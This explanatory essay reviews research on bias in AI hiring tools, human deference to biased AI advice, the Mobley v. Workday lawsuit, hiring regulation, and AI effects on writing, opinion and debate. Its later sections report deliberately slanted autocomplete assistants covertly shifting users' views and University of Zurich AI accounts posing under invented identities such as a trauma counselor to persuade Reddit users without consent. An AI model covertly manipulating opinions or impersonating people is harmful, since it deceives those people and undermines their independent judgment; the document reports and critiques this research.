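These remedies all aim to make a model treat identical candidates identically, which doesn't guarantee that different groups will succeed equally often. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on about 10,000 real applications with names and other personal details removed. For each model, it divided the selection rate of the least successful racial group by that of the most successful. US regulators treat a ratio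 below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. With GPT-4o, 59.3 percent of Native American applicants and 76.6 percent of Asian applicants scored high enough to count as selected, a ratio of 0.77. Across the nine models, the ratio ranged from 0.64 to 0.81.

The researchers work for Eightfold, a company whose own hiring model scored 0.96 in the same comparison, so they had an interest in the result. Their test also can't separate bias from real differences in qualifications, because it compares different people. A paired audit can show that changing a name has no effect, but it can't detect a model that gives too much weight to something one group is more likely to have, such as a degree from a famous university.

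## How people take over a model's bias, and who answers for it

The usual safeguard against a biased model is a person who reviews its recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected job applicants without human review. This safeguard depends on the reviewer noticing and correcting biased recommendations.

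There are reasons to doubt this even before looking at experiments. A recruiter who sees only the model's shortlist can't rescue anyone the model left off it. Bias is also hard to notice in a single case, because a recruiter never sees the same résumé under a different name. Suppose a reviewer can't tell which recommendations are biased, follows a fraction *f* of them, and otherwise treats the groups equally. Then

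gap after review = *f* × gap in the model's recommendations

If the model recommends one group 10 percentage points more often than another and the reviewer follows 80 percent of its recommendations, a gap of 8 points remains. The reviewer would have to ignore most of the recommendations to remove most of the gap.

### Biased advice about equal candidates

Wilson and colleagues studied 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people in the United States to test how people respond to biased advice. The decisions covered 16 occupations, eight well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and eight poorly paid, such as usher. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included him.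 Each remaining decision therefore included two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

The researchers scripted the AI recommendations. Participants first chose without advice, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order. To set the moderate bias, the researchers ranked the résumés with three language models built for search. The moderately biased advice either favored White candidates at the same rate as these models or reversed that preference. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

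| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice favored White candidates | Well-paid jobs: people chose mostly White candidates | Poorly paid jobs: advice favored White candidates | Poorly paid jobs: people chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, toward White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, toward other candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
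| Severe, toward White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, toward other candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People showed no significant preference when they received no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices were about as biased as the advice. The study's best-known figure, that people favored the recommended group up to 90 percent of the time, comes from cases where the advice was severely biased and the job was well paid. About half of the participants would have chosen mostly White candidates without the advice, so it shifted the result by about 41 percentage points.

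People followed the advice both when it favored White men for well-paid jobs and when it favored Black or Hispanic men. If it had merely given them an excuse to act on their own prejudice, the advice favoring Black or Hispanic men should have had much less effect.

The experiment's main weakness is that the candidates were equally qualified, so reviewers might reasonably have used the recommendation to break a tie. The results are good evidence that reviewers won't correct a bias among similar candidates, but they don't show that reviewers would accept a worse candidate over a better one. The simulated bias was also much larger than the gaps of a few points that most audits of recent chat models find. A smaller bias would affect fewer applicants but be harder to notice.

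The participants were online volunteers paid $8.65, and their choices did not affect who got a real job. Professional recruiters might be more careful, though in this sample people with hiring experience were no more resistant to the advice. The even split without advice is also weak evidence that people are fair when they work alone. Field experiments have found gaps of only a few percentage points among real employers, and this study was too small to detect a gap of that size.

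People who had a low opinion of the advice could still be influenced by it. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6 points less likely to choose mostly White candidates for well-paid jobs when severely biased advice favored the other group. Those who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49.3 points when it went against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognize a familiar bias more easily. Some participants may also have been more comfortable following advice that favored minority candidates. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the advice only after making their choices.

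Some participants took an Implicit Association Test about race and social status before they chose between candidates, and the others afterward. In comparisons with White candidates, taking the test first raised the preference for Black candidates in well-paid jobs by 13 percent and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7 percent. These figures are tentative because none of the individual comparisons was significant, although the order of the tasks significantly changed the overall difference between well-paid and poorly paid jobs.

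The experiment also doesn't show that the test helps people resist a biased AI, because the effect was an average over all the conditions, including those with no advice or neutral advice. Because the test was about race, people may also have guessed the experiment's purpose and chosen more carefully. Their test scores did not predict their decisions.

### Learning a bias from a machine

Following a biased recommendation affects one decision, but people may also absorb the bias and apply it when they judge alone. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a task with a known right answer.

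Researchers showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. They then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers. On new groups of faces, the classifier answered "sad" 65 percent of the time.

The classifier amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. Only 63 percent were correct, so the faces did not reliably predict people's answers. When a picture gives little information about the answer, the best guess is the more common one. To confirm this, Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on random answers of which 53 percent were "sad", and it called every group sad. When they used correct answers with the same small bias added, the classifier's bias stayed at 3 points. A program that writes "she"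 after every mention of a nurse amplifies bias in the same way.

In the last stage, 50 new people judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change theirs. Their first answers became more biased as they went on. They answered "sad" 49.9 percent of the time before interacting with the classifier and 56.3 percent during the interaction, rising to 61.4 percent in the final block. They gave these answers before seeing the classifier's, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

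The researchers repeated the experiment with people in place of the classifier. A second group saw the first group's answers and then judged new faces. They answered "sad" 54.8 percent of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. A third group then saw the second group's answers. In two further versions, the researchers gave participants false information about whether the answers came from an AI or a person.

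| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Increase in "sad" answers from before the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

People deferred to human answers almost three times as often when they believed the answers came from an AI. The classifier's bias was also stronger and more consistent than human bias, and over time people learned some of it even when they thought they were dealing with a person.

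Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but their main experiment covers only one pass through it. They did not train a second classifier on the answers of the people who had used the first. Those people were more biased than the original group, so a second classifier might well have been more biased than the first, but this is an inference. The researchers also did not establish how long the learned bias lasts.

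In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were traveling to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points led people to overestimate it too, by about 5 points when they used only that algorithm. An accurate algorithm improved their estimates. Participants who used both said the accurate one had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

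A third experiment dealt with a social stereotype. When the researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, 85 percent of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3 percent of financial managers. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at sets of the generated images for 1.5 seconds each, and chose again. They picked the White man 32.4 percent of the time before seeing the images and 38.2 percent after. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

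None of these experiments used a language model. The first used an image classifier, the second used simple programmed rules, and the third used an image generator. Wilson and colleagues used language models to write the résumés and set the level of moderate bias, but their participants saw only scripted recommendations. A chatbot can also give reasons for its advice, which might make a biased recommendation more persuasive or easier to catch. (Whether AI writing tools change people's attitudes is a separate question.)

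Asking recruiters to record their own judgment before they see the model's would probably reduce direct copying. But Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, and they became more biased anyway. So an employer would also need to check whether recruiters' independent judgments change after months of using the model.

### Whether people see AI as White

People's beliefs about AI affect how readily they accept its advice, and some of these beliefs may involve race. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal argued that robots, virtual assistants, stock images and films mostly portray AI as White, in color, ethnicity or both. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz tested whether people also associate AI with being White in *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

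Study participants in the United States, Japan and India tended to associate AI with being White, even when it had no face, voice, name or body (Dolan, 2026, *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*). This association was linked to greater trust in AI recommendations. Systems described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults were viewed less favorably.

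A link between perceived race and trust doesn't show that one causes the other. People who think highly of AI might associate it with whichever group they consider high in status. The finding also concerns trust in AI advice generally, not acceptance of biased advice. Glickman and Sharot showed that an AI label makes people defer more, but they did not measure what race participants imagined the AI to be. Researchers also disagree about whether people's racial biases toward robots persist outside the laboratory, according to Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?*

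### Mobley v. Workday

If a recruiter follows biased advice, the employer, the company that made the software, or both might be legally responsible. The most prominent US case on this is Mobley v. Workday, filed in 2023 in a federal court in California. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. In *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, Hale (2026) reports that Derek Mobley alleges that its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him.

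Mobley and three other plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Their central legal theory is disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using this theory to enforce civil rights laws (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*), which makes private lawsuits like Mobley's more important.

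On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly rejected Workday's latest attempt to have claims thrown out. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, describe the main results:

- Claims under California's anti-discrimination law can proceed, even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly did the screening from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.
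- One plaintiff can pursue a disability claim that the software penalizes indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave.
- A claim of discrimination against Asian Americans can't proceed, because the plaintiff had not obtained permission to add it.
- The plaintiffs can't argue that Workday is liable as an employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff. They had not obtained permission to add this argument either.

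At this stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so Lin did not rule on whether they are. The court has not found that Workday's software or a language model discriminated against anyone. The proposed classes cover six years of applications, starting before today's language models existed. Workday denies the claims. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company said that its technology considers only job qualifications and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

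The next dispute is whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November 10, 2026. In them, Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for broader classes that could include millions of applicants. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

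Workday argues that its customers' recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine responsibility job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The experiment by Wilson and colleagues weakens the first argument, because a human decision can still reproduce a biased recommendation. But the experiment doesn't help the plaintiffs show that Workday's recommendations were biased, or that a recruiter saw them. Lin allowed the age claim to go forward, reasoning that shared evidence could show whether the system disadvantages people over 40, however much weight each employer gives its recommendations. That evidence may be hard to produce. Workday says that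 the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages, and that their expert did not analyze age or give an opinion on causation.

### Rules on automated hiring

Laws on automated hiring differ in how much they rely on human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on it heavily. The act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk and requires its makers to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment, participants underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, which suggests that such awareness is hard to achieve.

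Europe's older data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means, with some exceptions. An employer that adds a human reviewer may therefore avoid the restriction, although regulators expect the review to be more than a formality.

Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, requires employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that play a substantial part in their decisions. It also lets rejected applicants appeal, with a human reviewing the decision where technically feasible. Because the applicant is challenging the decision, the reviewer has a reason to look for a mistake, but this review helps only applicants who appeal.

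Employers can't safely rely on the original texts of the EU and Colorado AI laws to know what they must do now. The EU's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. Colorado postponed its law from February to June 2026 while legislators debated rewriting it.

New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires employers to have their automated hiring tools independently audited for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audit compares outcomes only by sex, race and ethnicity, so it would miss the age and disability discrimination alleged in Mobley. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces human judgment, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by stating that its recruiters give the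 tool less weight, even if in practice they usually follow it.

Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but a state audit in December 2025 found problems with the city's enforcement. Mills also describes a Connecticut law, in force since October 2026, that prevents employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. This gives employers a reason to check the software they buy, whether or not a person reviews its output.

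Auditing the software alone doesn't show how recruiters will respond to it. A more informative test would compare recruiters' final choices with and without the software's recommendations, using candidates whose qualifications are known. Including some candidates who are clearly better than those it recommends would show whether recruiters correct its mistakes or only use it to break ties.

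## Effects on writing, opinion and public debate

A biased hiring recommendation affects the applicants for one job, but millions of people use the same few models to write and look things up. A slant that hardly matters in one email could therefore affect public debate when it is repeated across many people's writing and searches.

### Writing suggestions and cultural differences

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether writers from different countries sound more alike when an AI helps them. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States and randomly assigned about half of them to get autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favorite food, a public figure and a festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks off.

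The researchers represented each text as a vector, as earlier studies did for single words, and measured how similar two texts were by the cosine between their vectors. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Texts from the same country also became more alike.

Cosine similarity measures how alike two sets of texts are, but not which set moved toward the other, so the researchers compared AI-assisted texts from each country with unaided texts from the other. The suggestions moved Indian texts toward unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts toward unaided Indian writing by 0.12.

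The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for a food and Christmas first for a festival. This had little visible effect on the topics people chose. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions chose Christmas, as did 5 of the 36 who had them. The descriptions changed more. Indians who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

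Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to guess a writer's country. Its accuracy across all four topics fell from 90.6 percent for unaided texts to 83.5 percent for texts written with suggestions. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Since 36 of the 65 people with suggestions were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55 percent of the time, so the emails had lost nearly every sign of where they came from. (There were only 65 of them, and a request for leave is a formulaic text in any country.)

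The model wrote about half of the average Indian text and 42 percent of the average American one, so some of the similarity arises because the same model wrote part of each text. The experiment doesn't show that the suggestions changed how anyone wrote afterward without them. The significance tests overstate the certainty because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although each person's texts appear in many pairs.

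### Similar answers from different models

Switching to another company's model may not restore much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, 50 times per request. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared whole phrases when they described the same line of phone cases.

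A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues give the score for random pairs of answers to different requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this is too low a baseline, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. They found that pairs of answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. Some excess similarity remains, since the pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

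The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time, which drew mostly rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with 15 newer models and sorted the 750 answers by what they compared time to. They summarized the variety as an effective number of metaphors,

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is the share of each metaphor. Four equally common metaphors would give 4. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1 percent chose a river, and the effective number was 1.86. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

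They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind. That seems right about the size of the effect, though 85 percent is a high share for river metaphors. Neither study asked a few hundred people for a metaphor about time as a comparison, and many people might also have said "river".

The two teams also disagree about remedies. Jiang's team tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, but 61.2 percent of pairs still scored above 0.8. They think companies need to address the problem partly in training. Schaeffer's team found that changing the prompt, which any user can do, reliably raised the measured variety. In their data, the model offered several metaphors instead of one in 132 of the 750 answers, and 26 of the 37 metaphors appeared only in those lists. This suggests that an assistant that shows a few different options would give people ideas it almost never produces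 when it has to pick one.

### Plainer replies to some users

A model can also treat users differently according to how they write. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style used features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" instead of "I", and the other avoided them. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered both versions.

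In most of the models, emails and job applications written in response to prompts in the women-associated style used shorter words and were easier to read. GPT-4's replies were also less formal for all three kinds of document. The evidence that replies were shorter is less consistent. The replies didn't differ in politeness, although the women-associated prompts contained at least seven times as many polite expressions.

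The main comparison gives the direction and significance of these differences but not their size. A plainer email also isn't necessarily worse. When the researchers had an AI compare some of the replies, it mostly judged those to the men-associated prompts to be more authoritative and competent, Van Koevering said in Dunham (2026), *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*. Colleagues who receive such emails might judge them differently than the AI did. In the paper's example, the reply to the women-associated prompt also opens with a friendly offer to help. If the measurements included such openings, part of the difference comes from text that nobody would send.

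Van Koevering and Field checked whether the models were just mirroring the prompt. The prompt's complexity explained at most 34 percent of the variation in the reply's complexity. For emails, the prompt's formality explained 3.7 percent of the variation in the reply's formality. The researchers suggest that models may be using style as a proxy for gender.

Their own test with names counts against this. They added an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name, and it had virtually no effect. If a model inferred gender from a hedge and wrote more plainly because of it, "Sign off as Jennifer" ought to have done something too. A simpler explanation is that models answer a tentative, chatty request in a more relaxed tone, whoever wrote it. A hedge can set that tone without changing the average length of the words, so the mirroring test would miss it. (Explicit gender cues do matter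 in some tasks. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), models wrote more affectionate, polite and communal messages when the cue was female.)

Real men and women probably differ less than the two sets of rewritten prompts do. Hedges appeared in about 5 percent of the real WildChat prompts that Van Koevering and Field checked, and tag questions in less than 1 percent. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) compared prompts that men and women wrote for programming tasks and found no significant difference in length, spelling or punctuation, though women wrote "can you" more often. Still, anyone who hedges a lot may get a plainer draft and have no way of noticing, since they never see the reply to the same prompt without the hedges.

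### Assistants that lean one way

AI suggestions can change what people think as well as how they write. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people whose assistant favored one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. They were also significantly more likely to say afterward that they held that opinion.

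In a study published in Science Advances in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this to more contested questions, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. In two experiments with more than 2,500 people, some participants wrote a short essay with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had instructed to favor one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that these participants ended up almost half a point closer to the side the tool favored, on a five-point scale, than people without the tool. About three quarters of those who used the tool called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

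The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. These people probably disagreed most with the AI, which makes the result more convincing. Reading a suggestion while forming a sentence also seems to have its own effect, because the autocomplete tool moved opinions more than a plain list of the same arguments did, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

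The researchers warned some participants before they wrote, and others afterward, that the AI was biased, but "nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American.

These experiments show what a deliberately slanted assistant can do, but not that ordinary assistants have a slant this strong. They measured questionnaire ratings minutes after participants wrote, so they also don't show that the effect lasts. Naaman has pointed out that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could decide a US election, but that is a forecast the experiments didn't test.

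The same mechanism can work against bias. The University of Chicago psychologist Xuechunzi Bai, who led the word association study of GPT-4, and two colleagues ran a hiring exercise with 672 people. Their writing assistant subtly changed the language evaluators used as they wrote. The study, described in the University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked?*, concludes that this can reduce gender bias in evaluations, where telling people to be fair has often failed.

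### Correcting false beliefs

Models can also move people toward better-supported views. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the economists' view while remaining truthful. Agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale.

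Some of that drop may not be due to persuasion. Everyone in the experiment had the conversation, and people chosen for holding a belief strongly tend to give a milder answer the second time anyway. A 2024 study in Science by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand avoided this problem by having a comparison group discuss an unrelated topic. People who discussed a conspiracy theory they believed in with GPT-4 became about 20 percent less confident in it, and the change lasted at least two months.

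DiGiuseppe and Robison were mainly interested in the effect of warnings. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed toward the opposing party. In the strongest version, they also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The drop was then 0.86 points, 28 percent smaller than without a warning. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, 22.1 percent reversed their view, compared with 34.4 percent without a warning.

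This warning may have worked when Naaman's didn't because people in a conversation know that someone is trying to persuade them and can argue back, while someone typing an essay has nobody to argue with. Participants who got the strongest warning did write more, and their messages were more argumentative. The accusation of partisan bias may also be more effective than a general caution. However, the warning also made people more resistant to accurate information, which is a poor outcome.

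AI can make political disagreements less hostile without changing people's views much. In a 2023 experiment by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, people who disagreed about gun control chatted online, and an AI offered some of them politer ways to phrase their messages. The conversations went better, and nobody's views on gun policy changed much, which is arguably what we would want from a tool like this.

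### Support for whatever is already in force

In the autocomplete experiments, researchers gave the assistants a slant. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo looked for a slant already present in the model in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in Environmental Research Communications in 2026.

ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports the main test of whether chatbots favor existing policies. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. The chatbot advises against the pause, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot says to keep it. The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to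 100 percent, and presented each plan both as new and as existing policy. Six models gave 28,800 answers. They supported a plan about 70 percent of the time when it already existed and 34 percent when it was new.

Some coverage makes the effect sound much bigger. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, writes that models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course. That figure is a ratio of odds. The models were about twice as likely to support an existing plan (70 versus 34 percent), and those overall rates give an odds ratio of (0.70/0.30)/(0.34/0.66), or about 4.5. The published figure probably comes from comparing rates within each scenario, which can give a higher odds ratio than the overall rates do. In an invented example, support falls from 90 to 50 percent in one scenario and from 50 to 10 percent in another. The odds ratio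 is 9 in each, but the averages of 70 and 30 percent give about 5.4.

A habit of saying "no" could explain part of the result. In the turbine example, the chatbot answered "no" both times. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments with moral dilemmas in which models leaned toward "no" even when a rewording made "yes" the equivalent answer. The models were also more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, so this doesn't look like a simple copy of human caution. The Waterloo team phrased each scenario in two ways, but that would correct for a bias toward "no" only if the two phrasings reversed which answer keeps the policy.

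Preferring an existing policy can be sensible, since repealing one has its own drawbacks. The bias also has no fixed political direction, as it would favor keeping a fossil fuel subsidy in one country and a carbon tax in another. The researchers found no strong sign of it in advice about recipes or home heating. For cars, the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that chatbots recommended electric models more often to users in Norway than in Canada, but in both countries less often than people were already buying them.

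Nobody has measured whether staffers or voters follow such advice. Models may also give different people different answers on the same issue. In *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), models' answers about the environment shifted toward the user's stated ideology. Wynes recommends asking a chatbot to make the case for doing something new.

### Agents that join the debate

In all these studies, a person asked a model for help. Models can also take part in public discussion themselves, openly or under a human name.

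*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* had a model impersonate guests on Question Time, a BBC program in which politicians and other public figures answer audience questions. A representative sample of people rated the imitations above the real answers on all three qualities. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because transcribed live speech, with its false starts and interruptions, reads badly. But it shows that readers can't rely on how authentic an answer sounds to judge whether it is real. Most participants said that AI could not contribute anything valuable to public debate, and more than 90 percent kept their opinions about AI in debates after learning that they had rated AI-generated answers.

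Researchers at the University of Zurich conducted a more realistic test without the participants' consent. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, they ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counselor. In a draft report, the researchers claimed that the accounts changed minds several times as often as human commenters did. They decided not to publish after the forum's moderators objected, so the claim is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The experiment did show that AI accounts can take part in a debate forum for months.

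On Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, AI agents post and people are supposed to watch. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of independent participants. A post may also reflect what the owner told the agent to write, which makes the site a poor place to learn what agents do on their own.

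The usual forecast is that someone will run thousands of such accounts to make a fringe opinion look popular. Parts of this are clearly feasible, since Sean Westwood's program passed as a survey respondent and a few well-connected agents could overturn a convention in simulated networks. But the agents in those networks only chose between two words, and people in a real forum have friends, memories and other sources of news. Laboratory results on polarization among agents have the same limitation. To find out whether agents change a human debate, researchers would need to compare similar forums with and without them and follow the same people's opinions for months. They would also need consent, which the Reddit users never gave.
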